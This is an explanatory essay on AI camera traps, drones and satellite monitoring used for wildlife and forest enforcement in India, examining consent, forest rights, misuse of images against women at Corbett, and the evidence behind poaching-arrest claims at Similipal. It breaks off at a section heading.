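# Whose Values Do AI Surveillance Systems for Environmental Enforcement Serve?

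## How AI monitoring leads to enforcement, and where values enter

Environmental enforcement means finding and penalising people or firms that break laws on hunting, logging, grazing, farming or pollution. For most of its history it relied on foot patrols, informers and inspectors' visits. Forest departments, park agencies and conservation groups have since added cameras that identify what they photograph, drones, satellite images and models that predict where offences will happen. A monitoring system consists of the sensor, the model, the alert, the ranger or inspector who responds, and the penalty. Its operator is the body that runs it and acts on its alerts. The affected people are those being monitored and those whose livelihood or safety depends on what the operator does. Many are poor or Indigenous, and some have legal rights to the land where the cameras photograph them.

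### The case for enforcement

About 4,500 wild tigers remain, two-thirds of them in India. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) credits their recovery from a steep decline largely to governments and conservation groups, which committed in 2010 to curbing poaching and protecting habitat. The recovery is fragile because more than a third of India's tigers live outside the reserves, where forest guards have less training and equipment.

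Poaching is illegal hunting, whether by a family snaring a deer to eat or a gang selling tiger skins. Some of these hunters carry guns. In late 2022 Dertien and colleagues put seven cameras in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, near the Nepal border, and one photographed the same group on two dates with a gun and knives, the second time with a dead deer. A tiger had passed that spot three days before the second visit. In April 2020 an armed group killed twelve rangers in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A camera can warn a patrol before it walks into armed hunters, a benefit that Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*. Although they worry a good deal about surveillance, they accept that enforcement may sometimes require watching people without their knowledge.

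### From sensor to penalty

The Dudhwa cameras were TrailGuard AI units. The American nonprofit RESOLVE presents them in *TrailGuard AI and Nightjar* as help for understaffed agencies facing poachers and illegal loggers. A motion sensor wakes the camera, which takes four images. A model running on a chip inside the camera then estimates the probability that the images show, for example, a tiger or a person. If the probability passes a set level, the camera sends a photograph as an alert to officials' phones over the mobile network. In the central Indian trials, officials received the alert 30 to 42 seconds after the detection.

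Software does less from this point. A staff member looks at the photograph, checks where the camera is and decides whether the person in it is a poacher. Dertien and colleagues' "working hypothesis", which they did not test, is that staff can make this judgement. If the staff member decides the person is a poacher, a team goes out, and a warning, fine, arrest or court case may follow.

TrailGuard belongs to the first of three types of system, in which a model trained on labelled pictures sorts camera images into classes such as "tiger", "person" or "vehicle". The model may run inside the camera or on a nearby computer.

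Satellite change detection compares images of the same ground from different dates and flags patches where a change in reflected light suggests tree loss. It can cover a whole state, but it cannot show who cleared a patch or whether they had a right to. Officials who act on these flags often use "encroachment" to mean farming or building on land they class as forest, even if the rights to it are unsettled.

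The third family of systems ranks places for patrols or inspectors to visit. A model trained on records of past offences scores each square of a park, or each factory, by the chance that a visit would uncover an offence. PAWS, a tool for planning wildlife patrols, works this way.

### The choices that carry values

An operator has to tell a system what to look for. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, a free alerting program that field organisations run on their own computers. The operator picks the species to watch for, a minimum confidence for each (0.50 by default) and the email addresses that get the alert. The underlying detector also labels people and vehicles, and these labels can trigger alerts too, but there is no label for "poacher". Fergus concedes that the capability that alerts rangers to a poacher may also alert them to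 a resident collecting firewood. This happened with TrailGuard in the central Indian trial, where three cameras within 300 metres of a village sent daily pictures of people grazing cattle or gathering forest products.

The operator chooses the confidence level according to which mistakes it will tolerate, since a higher level sends staff less junk but makes the system miss more. Dertien and colleagues want junk filtered out because rangers who receive too much of it may stop looking, which is a problem for the operator. For villagers, the false alarms that matter are alerts about people or activities that break no law, and no confidence setting removes these. Suppose 200 people walk past a camera in a month and two of them are hunting illegally. A perfect detector of people sends 200 alerts, and 198 are false alarms in this sense. Whether these do harm depends on the ranger who reads them.

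Someone must also decide who receives the alerts. Dertien and colleagues suggest including village leaders, so that they can warn herders about a tiger. When the target is poachers, they advise camouflaging the cameras and training only forest staff, since knowledge of the locations could spread. The same device can therefore be used to warn a village or to watch it secretly. In Corbett Tiger Reserve, according to the University of Cambridge, local officials and male villagers turned cameras and drones on women. Images may also leave the country where they were taken. Fergus's earlier platform, Conservation AI, sent every image to servers in the United Kingdom, including those of people in Uganda, Kenya and South Africa.

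The operator sets the policy for responding to alerts, and that policy is not part of the model. A photograph of a man with an axe could lead to a conversation, a fine, a night in custody or the loss of a home. Sandbrook and colleagues propose that operators apply two tests from human rights law: necessity (whether any less intrusive means would reach the goal) and proportionality (whether the benefit justifies the intrusion). They think a real crisis may justify extensive surveillance, but they add that declaring a crisis is itself a political act.

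People adversely affected by an alert have few places to complain. On 20 March 2026, India's Supreme Court declined to hear a petition about camera traps and drones that record forest communities without notice or consent. *Wildlife Surveillance & Tribal Privacy* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the judges referred the petitioner to the environment ministry and other authorities, although a lawyer had told them that an earlier submission had received no reply. One of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, said that forest guards could not protect wildlife alone and that the state had to use technology.

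International rules are no further along. IUCN (2025), the union of governments and conservation groups that sets much of the field's policy, adopted a resolution acknowledging that it has no union-wide policy on AI and calling for one. More than 95% of members backed it, according to the University of Cambridge Conservation Research Institute's *Social and Political Implications of Conservation Technology*. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a stronger proposal, which would give affected groups authority over deployment thresholds in high-risk systems and require public reporting of incidents and timely remedies. Applied to a forest camera, this would mean that villagers help decide when it may report a person.

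Last, someone has to choose which map of boundaries and rights to use. A camera or satellite shows where a person is, but only the map can show whether that person is an offender. If the map is wrong or incomplete, the error carries into every later step, however accurate the model is.

### Consent and the Forest Rights Act

Free, prior and informed consent means that the people affected by a decision agree to it without pressure, before it is made, and with full information. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires it before any relocation of Indigenous peoples from their land. The declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends largely on national law. Sandbrook and colleagues ask operators of monitoring technology to seek this consent from people the devices may observe, and to keep seeking it as the work goes on, but they allow an exception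 for law enforcement. This is a large exception, because a picture can harm someone most when it is used for enforcement.

India's *Scheduled Tribes and Other Traditional Forest Dwellers (Recognition of Forest Rights) Act* (2006), usually called the Forest Rights Act, came into force at the end of 2007. Neither colonial nor independent governments had properly recorded the rights of people living on land they took as state forest, which the Act's preamble calls a "historical injustice". The Act covers forest-dwelling Scheduled Tribes, which are communities that the state lists for special protection, and other families who have lived in and depended on the forest for three generations, defined as 75 years. Both groups must have been there before 13 December 2005.

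The rights include living on and farming up to four hectares of land that people already occupy, and collecting and selling "minor forest produce" such as bamboo, honey, medicinal plants and brushwood. Fishing and grazing are also covered, as is managing forest that a community has traditionally protected. These rights apply even in wildlife sanctuaries and national parks. The Act excludes hunting and trapping, so the group with the gun in Dudhwa could not have invoked it. But the herders and gatherers who filled the other cameras' daily alerts were doing things it lists as rights.

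Recognition starts with the *gram sabha*, the assembly of all adults in a village, which receives and checks claims, maps the land and passes a resolution. A sub-divisional committee examines the resolution, and a district committee makes the final decision. The Act forbids officials to evict forest dwellers from land they occupy until this process is complete. The state must meet six conditions before it can resettle people from a "critical wildlife habitat". These include establishing that their presence threatens irreversible damage to a species, concluding that coexistence is not a reasonable option, and obtaining the assembly's free informed consent in writing. The Act's penalties are weak by comparison. Officials who violate its rules on recognising rights face a fine of at most 1,000 rupees, and no fine if they did not know of the offence or had exercised due diligence to prevent it.

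Two decades on, many forest rights claims in India remain open. States had received 5,401,561 claims by 30 June 2026, according to a minister's answer reported in Kashmir Life's *Only 6,020 Titles Distributed Against 46,090 FRA Claims in Jammu Kashmir*. Just under half had led to titles, a third had been rejected, and 1,045,970 were still pending. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has Distributed 6,020 Forest Rights Titles Under FRA* reports that 604,969 of the pending claims dated from the previous three years, so about 441,000 were older. The backlog is growing, with 932,834 new claims and 682,263 settled between January 2021 and January 2026, according to an official answer in the Parliament of India.

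Some of the reasons go back to how the state acquired the forest. Campaigners for the law write in *What Is This Act About?* that officials often declared land to be government forest without recording who lived there or how they used it, so claimants may have no documents to show. Others come from how officials handle claims. The central government's *Forest Rights Act Guidelines* (2012) told the states to address poor awareness of the law and rejections based on demands for particular kinds of evidence. Activists quoted in Down To Earth's *Nearly 48,000 rejected community forest rights claims show FRA implementation failures* (2026) still blame arbitrary denials, old census data and flawed atlases of forest rights. Satyam Shrivastava (2026), in *Why are forest villages in Madhya Pradesh still under the control of...*, asks why residents must prove their rights in villages where the state's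 forest department itself settled them.

Over large areas, land claims are unsettled, and a forest department's boundary file records one party's position in an open dispute. An unsettled claim does not by itself prove the boundary wrong, and some claims are surely invalid. Still, using the file as ground truth builds the department's position into the monitoring system before any images are processed.

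### Aligned with whom

Researchers call the effort to make AI systems act on the right aims "alignment", but the term doesn't specify whose aims those are. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish several uses of it, two of which matter for forest cameras. In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task that its makers or users set. In the second, it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in the society where it is used, so the judgement covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. A camera that detects every passer-by does well by the first definition, but judging it by the second requires knowing what rangers do with the detections.

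*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who never use the system. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the others' expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) uses the same scheme. Both works are about AI assistants, but the scheme also applies to conservation monitoring, where the forest department is the user and the herder is a member of society who doesn't use the system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, had already argued that alignment needs principles for deciding whose interests count and how to trade them off. In conservation, there are interests to weigh on both sides, because the forest department also acts for tigers and for a public that wants them to survive.

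A monitoring system can cause harm when it fails and also when it works correctly. An early version of Trap Tracker RT opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. Fergus fixed this by adding a check that the file was complete. But a camera could also correctly photograph a woman carrying brushwood out of a sanctuary and send an alert within a minute, and a ranger could fine her while her village's claim to gather there is still pending before the district committee. Jha and colleagues call the first kind of harm "harms from incompetence" and the second "harms from misdirected competence". A better model prevents the first kind but may increase the second, because it detects more people like her.

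The two can also occur together. Jha and colleagues put predictive policing under incompetence because its models learn biased patterns from past records. A model that ranks places to patrol can learn the same kind of bias and still please the managers who bought it. Much depends on the objective, meaning what the operator builds or manages the system to increase or reduce. Arrests are easier to count than living animals, so they tend to become the proxy, the measurable stand-in for what the operator wants. A department that rewards its staff for arrests may make more arrests among the villagers nearest the cameras and still lose tigers to hunters who know where the cameras are.

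## Corbett Tiger Reserve: cameras, drones and the women who use the forest

Women gathering firewood often walk past camera traps at Corbett Tiger Reserve, which covers nearly 1,300 square kilometres of the northern Indian state of Uttarakhand. The cameras take a picture when something moves in front of them. Forest staff use them mainly to count tigers, and the estimate that Corbett has one of the highest tiger numbers in the world is based on their pictures, according to Mongabay India. Staff also use the cameras to identify tigers that may have attacked someone, which benefits the villages around the reserve.

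Trishant Simlai, a wildlife biologist who moved into social science, wanted to know how the cameras affected people. He had seen officials stop women from entering forests and take their sickles, as he told Mongabay India (2025), so he began with some sympathy for the women. From October 2018 to December 2019, as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, he did ethnographic fieldwork around Corbett, spending long periods among the people he was studying, observing and interviewing them.

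Simlai interviewed 270 people about how women use the forest and how cameras and drones affect them. The interviewees included villagers and forest officials, and the work covered 21 villages, according to ETV Bharat's *Silence Of Women Is The Hidden Cost of Conservation* (2024). Simlai and Chris Sandbrook published the findings about women in *The Gendered Forest* (2024). Neither its abstract nor the University of Cambridge's announcement gives a sampling method, so the 270 may not be a cross-section of the villages.

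### Silence near the cameras

The women go into the forest for firewood, grass, herbs and honey, and to get away from home in a region where domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread. Among themselves they can smoke, drink and talk about sex or their fathers-in-law. They can also sing, which their villages forbid except at ceremonies. "We sing because we feel alive in the forest," one of them said, according to Down To Earth. Singing can also warn tigers and elephants, which may attack people who surprise them. One woman who knew of a tigress with cubs nearby told Simlai that she relied on loud voices to warn it.

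Women who use the forest at Corbett go quiet near cameras. *Negotiating The Gaze* (Simlai, 2019) recounts an exchange between two women collecting firewood. One said that "he" had hit her the night before, and the other hushed her because a camera was nearby. The women did not know whether the cameras took photos or video, or whether they recorded sound, and the men who ran them sometimes claimed that they could see and hear everything. One woman said that a camera made her feel like a thief even when she was picking up dead wood, which is legal. Some women changed how they dressed. Others took routes deeper into the forest, where the vegetation is dense and they are more likely to run into an elephant. Several told Simlai that they had stopped going into the forest altogether.

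Much of the women's fear concerned people at home. A woman from a nearby village had walked past a camera while smoking a *beedi*, a hand-rolled cigarette, and a neighbour told Simlai that the woman was lucky the camera was inactive, because the picture would have shamed her. Most of the men he interviewed thought that women wasted time in the forest. Some were keen to see pictures of their wives, and many liked the cameras because the women came home sooner. The pictures were not hard to get because, by Simlai's account, even the most junior forest employee in India can open camera-trap images, and guards tend to be on good terms with the men of nearby villages. The cameras that staff had installed to count tigers therefore also served husbands who wanted to keep track of their wives, although this was never an official purpose.

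### The 2017 photograph

The worst misuse of a picture happened in 2017, the year before Simlai's fieldwork began. Forest staff had hidden a camera at the edge of the reserve to photograph tigers and elephants. Residents of a nearby village had no toilets and used the same ground, and the camera photographed an autistic woman relieving herself there. Men working for the forest department shared the picture in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. The woman was a Dalit, a member of the castes at the bottom of India's hierarchy, once called "untouchable". In response, people from her village set fire to camera traps and, according to Banerjee (2024) in *Uttrakhand*, threatened to burn a forest station.

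Accounts differ on who shared it. Mongabay India blames a forest guard from a privileged caste and a couple of forest watchers from the woman's own village, while NDTV's *Wildlife Cameras Surveil Women Without Consent In Corbett National Park* (2024) describes young men with temporary forest jobs. They needed no technical skill, because camera traps store their pictures on memory cards and anyone who gets hold of an unsecured card can copy them.

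Simlai must have pieced the episode together from what others told him. But an official inquiry could check it more easily than most of the other findings, because the members of those groups saw the picture and the villagers destroyed government property.

Staff used other pictures against people. Some officials told Simlai that they had reported young couples whom the cameras photographed being intimate in the forest, and in one case a picture of a village couple went to the police.

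### Drones and caste

Drones, unlike camera traps, can be steered towards particular people. Simlai and Sandbrook describe several incidents in which drones flew close above women of the Van Gujjars, a pastoral people whom the authorities have repeatedly evicted from forests. The women were walking home with firewood and grass on their heads, and they dropped their loads and ran for cover. According to the University of Cambridge, rangers deliberately flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest and stop them collecting what they had a legal right to collect.

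The crews treated privileged and marginalised villages differently. The men in charge of the drones all belonged to privileged castes. Before flying over a village of mostly privileged people, they asked the headman's permission and took his advice on where to look for animals or "suspicious" newcomers. They arrived unannounced in villages of mostly marginalised people, where they sometimes falsely claimed that the drone could recognise faces and was linked to people's identity cards. Some forest staff told Simlai that the purpose was to create an "atmosphere of terror".

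In his doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the Panoptic Gaze* (which reports 13 months of fieldwork, not 14), Simlai argues that surveillance worsened existing discrimination by caste, class and gender. His observations of the drone crews are good evidence that they discriminated. It is harder to tell whether the drones made the discrimination worse, because he could not observe how the same men behaved before they had them.

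Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve who later headed the state's forest service, told Mongabay India that he was unsure whether the drones, or the thermal-camera towers the reserve acquired in 2016, worked better than foot patrols. He said such technology can be a gimmick, convenient for showing a visiting minister that everything is under watch. If foot patrols work as well, the drone flights would fail the test of necessity.

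### How strong the evidence is

Simlai watched some of this himself, including how the crews treated villages differently. Other findings come from forest staff describing their own conduct, and these deserve extra weight because the staff had good reason to keep quiet about spreading terror or informing on couples. NDTV reported a claim that some personnel secretly put cameras in the dry stream beds that women use as paths into the forest. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from local activists and gatherers, and only the department's records of camera locations could settle it.

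The women know their own fear best, but interviews with them cannot show whether it has led to more tiger attacks. It is plausible that quieter women surprise more tigers, and the women believe this, but testing it would require comparing the number of attacks near cameras and away from them. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed. The university mentions her death right after describing the quieter singing, but it offers no evidence that a camera contributed to it. Simlai lists tigers among the villagers' main worries, ahead of surveillance.

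Fourteen months of ethnography and 270 interviews can establish that a practice exists and how it works, but not what share of drone flights the crews aimed at women or what share of guards pass pictures around. Jaime Paneque-Gálvez, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico who assessed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Wildlife surveillance technology used to observe women without their consent* (2024), suspects that similar harms occur in many other places. This is conjecture, though an earlier survey supports one part of it.

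### Human bycatch

Conservationists call images or recordings of people from devices meant for wildlife "human bycatch", after the unwanted animals caught in fishing nets. *Human Bycatch* (Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams, 2018) reports a survey of researchers who had published ecology and conservation studies using camera traps. More than 90% of the 235 who replied had pictures of people. The three wrote in The Conversation that fewer than 9% of those with such pictures had set out to take them. These figures come from published researchers who chose to answer, so they may not hold for forest departments, and they don't measure harm. But they make it very unlikely that Corbett's cameras were unusual in photographing people.

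Such pictures can become evidence even if nobody planned it. The Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation nonprofit, photographed men carrying guns through areas closed to hunting, once in Mongolia and once in Kyrgyzstan. Local law required its researchers to hand over the pictures, and in Kyrgyzstan the whole community lost its annual conservation bonus, a considerable sum. Koustubh Sharma, the trust's science director, told Mongabay India that he wondered afterwards whether the person had been given enough warning. He does not object to using camera traps against poachers, but he thinks that if operators want to deter people, they should warn them first, as they would with CCTV.

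### The forest department's reply

Saket Badola, Corbett's field director, called the allegations about women "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said that the cameras were for counting wildlife and reducing conflict between animals and people, and that the drones were for rescues and for tracking animals that come near villages. He added that the reserve had used camera traps since 2006 and that no villager had ever complained, although they could have gone to his staff, the district administration or the police.

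Part of this answers a claim that Simlai does not make, that the state put up cameras to spy on people. Some headlines gave that impression, and Simlai thinks the press sensationalised his work. He says his paper does not even contain the word "spy". Bhartari also believes nobody placed the cameras to photograph people, but he adds that misuse is always possible. The disagreement over the drones is real, because Simlai and Sandbrook allege intent and Badola denies it.

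The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Villagers burned cameras in 2017, which suggests they objected to them. The department classes some Dalit and tribal villages as encroachments. Simlai expects that if a woman from one of these villages reported a guard, officials would first ask what she was doing in the forest. He also found that women who had always feared the cameras had never thought of them as a matter of consent or privacy.

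R.K. Mishra, the state's chief wildlife warden, at first promised to investigate and to take the villagers into his confidence. About a week later, Banerjee reported that Mishra had asked how women came to be in places where, he said, the rules prohibit people from moving around. Mishra also accused Simlai of breaking a promise to share sensitive findings with the department. Simlai replies that the department's permission was for separate research on its own staff, and that he needed no permission to interview people in villages outside its jurisdiction.

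Both men may be right about access, but in different places. Mongabay (2024) reports that women may gather in some areas at the forest's fringe. Staff put cameras both in the reserve's core and in the buffer zone, where the rules allow some human activity. Whether a particular woman was trespassing depends on where the camera stood and whose map one uses.

The department gave the investigation to Badola, who runs the reserve and had already dismissed the allegations. The Uttarakhand State Commission for Women also demanded a detailed report and strict action against the employee who circulated the 2017 picture, according to Pioneer Edge's *USCW takes cognisance of alleged privacy breach in CTR camera trap case*. Neither inquiry appears to have led to published findings.

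### The petition to the Supreme Court

Simlai then asked India's Supreme Court to have the central and state governments set up an expert committee to write guidelines for the ethical use of surveillance technology in forest reserves across the country. He does not want a ban, and one of his lawyers, Salman Khurshid, accepted at the hearing that surveillance helps conservation. Khurshid said the aim was to protect the privacy of women who live in the forest and to stop anyone using the data against them.

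The environment ministry and the National Tiger Conservation Authority have technical guidelines on monitoring wildlife. According to Amisha Shrivastava, the petition objected that these have no safeguards for people in the pictures. The guidelines do not require prior notice, consent, the redaction of people photographed unintentionally or openness about how staff handle the data, and people in the pictures have no procedure for seeking redress. Simlai's lawyers argued that the lack of regulation had led to violations of the constitutional rights to equality and privacy, and that those who collect the images have a duty under data protection law to keep them secure. The petition extended the concern to Kaziranga, Hemis and Ranthambore national parks and possibly the whole country, but fieldwork at one reserve cannot support extending it that far.

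Some of these safeguards would be easy to put in place. A sign can give notice, and a locked memory card would make it harder to share a picture. Getting consent takes more work. When a friend asked Simlai whether researchers would now have to seek permission from villages and their assemblies, he answered that of course they would, although he concedes that conservation projects often have very short timelines.

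The Supreme Court of India turned the case away in a two-page order, *Trishant Tapankumar Simlai versus State of Uttrakhand & Ors* (2026). The judges noted that the petition rested entirely on research papers by Simlai and his co-authors, and said it was undisputed that he had not yet taken any suggestions to the authorities. They wrote that he was free to do so now and that they had no reason to doubt the authorities would give his suggestions due consideration. They did not mention the unanswered submission that one of his lawyers had raised at the hearing, perhaps because they did not count it as a set of suggestions.

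The judges did not decide whether photographing people in a forest without their knowledge violates their rights, so a later case could still raise the question. They also did not set the ministry a deadline, and it does not appear to have announced any rules on human bycatch in the eight months since. Courts commonly send petitioners to the government first, but for the women around Corbett, this means any new protection depends on officials choosing to provide it.

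### How much of this was AI

None of the harms that Simlai describes required AI. Men took pictures from memory cards, flew drones at people and frightened villagers with a facial-recognition system that did not exist. Better image recognition would not have prevented any of this. But some operators are adding automated sorting and live alerts to the same kinds of device.

Live alerts would spread pictures faster and to more phones. In 2017 someone had to fetch a memory card and look through it. TrailGuard sends its pictures to officials' phones within a minute, and any of those officials can forward them. In November 2026, officials at Udanti-Sitanadi Tiger Reserve in Chhattisgarh were testing an AI camera system that sends WhatsApp alerts about animals and "suspicious human activity", according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests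 AI cameras* (2026). Men at Corbett shared the photograph of the woman on WhatsApp and one other service.

Someone also has to decide who in the images looks suspicious. Simlai saw a forest officer at Corbett label two men from a marginalised community criminals because of how they were dressed in a camera-trap image, even as his staff told him that the department had hired the men to dig a canal. One officer's mistake does not by itself refute Dertien and colleagues' hypothesis that staff can recognise a poacher in a photograph.

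The same software could also protect people if it ran inside the camera, where it could detect a person and blur or delete the picture before anyone saw it. This is one form of the redaction that Simlai's lawyers found missing from the official guidelines. A working version would have kept the 2017 photograph off the memory card. It would also have removed the pictures of the armed group in Dudhwa, so a department that wants evidence against poachers has a reason not to use it.

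## Similipal Tiger Reserve: AI cameras, arrests and house raids

Similipal Tiger Reserve covers 2,750 square kilometres of the eastern Indian state of Odisha. The forest department there uses TrailGuard AI cameras to catch people, whereas the cameras that men misused at Corbett had been put up by staff mainly to count tigers. A photograph at Similipal can lead to a night-time chase, a house search and time in custody. Officials credit the system with a large fall in poaching.

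### From the camera to the house raid

The camera is about the size of a marker pen. Staff fix it to a tree above eye level, angled down at a trail, and hide its separate transmitter higher up or behind the tree. Sending a picture takes far more power than analysing one, so the model is used largely to save battery. It discards pictures of moving leaves and the like on the device, which lets the camera send about 2,300 images on one charge, according to Dertien and colleagues. Where there is no mobile signal, a radio relay can deliver a picture in three to ten minutes.

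The Hindu's *AI-fit cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve send poaching plummeting*, published in February 2025, describes how the reserve's cameras are used. The camera sorts what it photographs into classes such as animals, humans and vehicles, and within 30 to 40 seconds transmits the picture to a big screen in a control room at headquarters. Staff then pass the information on over WhatsApp groups and VHF radio. The newspaper says the model looks for poachers, but "poacher" is not among the classes the newspaper lists.

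A patrol may go straight to the spot, or staff may identify the person and go to his home later. "House raids based on photo identification have given very good results," Samrat Gowda, the reserve's deputy director, told The Hindu. Odisha Today's *AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary* (2025) describes one such case. The department had opened a file on an unnatural death the year before. Staff then used camera alerts to identify suspects, obtained a search warrant and raided their homes. They found three handmade guns, four bows and five arrows, and arrested four people.

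Some of these pictures have reached the public. Susanta Nanda, a senior forest official in Odisha, posted pictures and videos of three suspects on Twitter and congratulated the staff who had arrested them in raids on their village. Some people replied that they wanted the men killed, according to The New Indian. Presumably no court had tried the men yet, and if staff had matched a face to the wrong name, a later acquittal would not have undone the harm caused by the posts.

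### The official figures

In the ten months before The Hindu's article, the system helped staff arrest 96 people and seize more than 86 country-made guns. The reserve then had 100 to 150 of the cameras. More than 40 of the arrests came in December. The same month, The New Indian Express's *AI cameras bring down poaching in Similipal* (2025) reported a forest department case study that also found a decline in poaching, but it counted more than 40 arrests since the cameras arrived. The two totals may cover different periods.

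By August 2026 the network had grown to about 900 AI cameras in the reserve's two divisions and three other forest divisions, according to OrissaPOST's *500 more AI cams in STR for wildlife protection* (2026). The department had bought another 500 for 22.5 million rupees, or 45,000 rupees each. Some of the reserve's cameras can turn and zoom, and some detect smoke from forest fires. Prakash Chand Gogineni, the field director, expected the new cameras to increase real-time coverage by nearly 50%. He said the network had helped catch "several people" trying to enter illegally, but did not update the total of 96 arrests.

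The largest operation on record took place in February 2026. Cameras detected a group entering the sanctuary on a Thursday night, and staff from three forest ranges and a special tiger protection force pursued them for hours. The 39 people surrendered with nine guns, gunpowder and more than 20 bows and arrows, according to ThePrint's *AI-backed surveillance leads to surrender of 39 armed poachers in Odisha's Similipal* (2026). Sambad English's *39 poachers surrender with weapons in Odisha's Similipal thanks to AI cameras* reported that officials also mentioned intelligence, so the cameras may not have been solely responsible. The number of people is also uncertain, because Tathya's *AI Foils Similipal Poaching* describes what appears to be the same operation, also with nine guns, but has 22 "armed villagers" surrendering.

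Smaller cases followed. At 1:35 am on 28 March 2026, staff received a photograph that, according to the department's press note, showed suspicious movement. A team hid near the spot and caught one man as he tried to flee, according to OrissaPOST's *AI trap helps arrest poacher in Similipal*. In July, a camera led staff to four men aged 23 to 65, who had two guns, gunpowder and head torches. OrissaPOST's *AI-enabled camera helps nab four poachers in Similipal Tiger Reserve* (2026) reports that they went into custody after failing to get bail.

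### What a picture of a person can prove

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras send 1,000 pictures of people to the control room and 30 of these show armed hunters. The other 970 show herders, women with firewood, villagers on their way home and forest staff. Even if the model never mistakes a monkey or a bush for a person, an official who treated every alert as a hunter would be right 3% of the time.

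Whoever reads the picture therefore judges whether the person in it is guilty. An official might recognise 90% of hunters and wrongly suspect 10% of everyone else. If 30 of 1,000 pictures show hunters, this official would flag 27 hunters and 97 other people, so only 22% of the suspects would be hunters. If the 1,000 pictures were taken at night in a remote valley and 600 showed hunters, the same official would flag 540 hunters and 40 other people, so 93% of the suspects would be hunters, with no improvement in skill or software.

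Real officials may do better than this, since a gun is often visible. They may also do worse if they start out suspecting certain groups, and government agencies have sometimes told them to. In January 2025, the forest department of the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh ordered staff to use dog squads to search the homes of nomadic tribes, and to watch people selling blankets, herbs or dried fruit in tiger areas. Three days later, the central government's Wildlife Crime Control Bureau asked the directors of tiger reserves to identify nomadic people as a preventive measure. The campaigners' chronology *Summary of key developments till date since NTCA ordered relocation* records both orders. Lawyers and rights groups objected that the orders discriminate and violate privacy.

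Before raiding a house, staff must also judge who the person in the picture is. What they find in the house can give limited support to that identification. A homemade gun is good evidence that someone in the house had a gun, but weaker evidence that he is the man in the photograph. A bow is weaker evidence still, because people in the district have long hunted with bows.

### What the arrests measure

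Arrests go up if there are more hunters in the forest, but also if the department installs more cameras, sends out more patrols or searches more houses. The 96 arrests could therefore have happened whether poaching rose, fell or stayed the same. There appear to be no public figures on how many led to convictions.

The Hindu reported that encounters with armed poachers had become much less common. Gowda, the official it quotes, is well placed to know, but he also helps run the system. He hoped poaching could fall by at least 80% if the trend continued, a figure that is easy to misread as a result already achieved. Even a real fall in encounters would have more than one explanation. Dertien and colleagues expect poachers to avoid trails where they know there are cameras, so alerts and encounters could both fall while the hunting moved elsewhere.

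Dertien and colleagues left it to future research to find out when and where poaching falls after an operator installs the system. Several of them had a stake in the answer. They include TrailGuard's inventor and RESOLVE staff, and Clemson News' *Clemson student's deployment of novel camera alert system TrailGuard AI* identifies another co-author as an adviser to Nightjar, which makes TrailGuard. A good test would count snares, carcasses and gunshots per kilometre patrolled, before and after installation, in areas with cameras and similar areas without. In August 2026, the department was spreading the 500 new cameras over 1,300 forest beats, the small areas that individual guards look after. It could have run such a test by drawing lots for which beats got cameras first.

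Local reporting suggests that poaching has continued. In July 2026 the department had 214 anti-poaching camps and about 1,000 staff in the reserve for the monsoon. Officials said that extra staff, better roads, modern communications and AI cameras had together strengthened security, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Yet OrissaPOST's *214 anti-poaching camps set up in Similipal* (2026) reports that poachers were still getting in and killing tigers. An earlier OrissaPOST report said that hunting persisted in the core despite the AI cameras. Hunters were targeting sambar (a large deer), spotted deer and wild boar, it said, and larger-scale poachers were still going after elephants and tigers.

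### Do the tiger counts support the claim?

The number of tigers has risen. A 2018 national report put it at eight adults, according to The Wire. Deccan Chronicle's *Tiger population grows in Odisha* reported that camera traps photographed 16 tigers in 2021–22 and that a state survey found 27 in 2023–24. An internal survey in late 2025 found 32, plus nine cubs, according to Odisha Bytes' *Similipal's Internal Survey Puts Tiger Count At 32 From 27 Last Year*. The latest figure, from July 2026, is 35 adults, including 19 of the dark-coated tigers the reserve is known for. The department has sent this result to the Wildlife Institute of India for verification, according to OrissaPOST's *Similipal tiger count rises to 35* (2026).

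These numbers are good news but weak evidence that the cameras helped. The steepest recent rise, from 16 to 27, came before the ten months in which staff made the 96 arrests. The forest department also conducted the surveys since 2023 itself, and surveyors who put out more camera traps tend to find more tigers. The department has also brought in tigers from outside to reduce inbreeding. *Why is Odisha's genetic rescue of tigers unique?* (Maharana, 2026) reports that one of them, a tigress from the western state of Maharashtra, gave birth to four cubs in May 2026. The cubs are too young to be among the 35 adults, but they will complicate later comparisons. So will a plan to restore 500 hectares of grassland for tigers' prey, described in OrissaPOST's *500 hectares grassland to be revived to boost tiger population* (2026).

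The national tiger census should give a more independent figure, although forest departments do much of its fieldwork too. ThePrint reports that the final results are due in July 2027. Even these will not settle whether poaching has declined, because if many hunters are after deer and boar, the number of tigers could grow for years while hunting continued, at least until prey ran short. There appears to be no independent count of prey or poaching at Similipal to support the claimed decline.

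### The danger to guards

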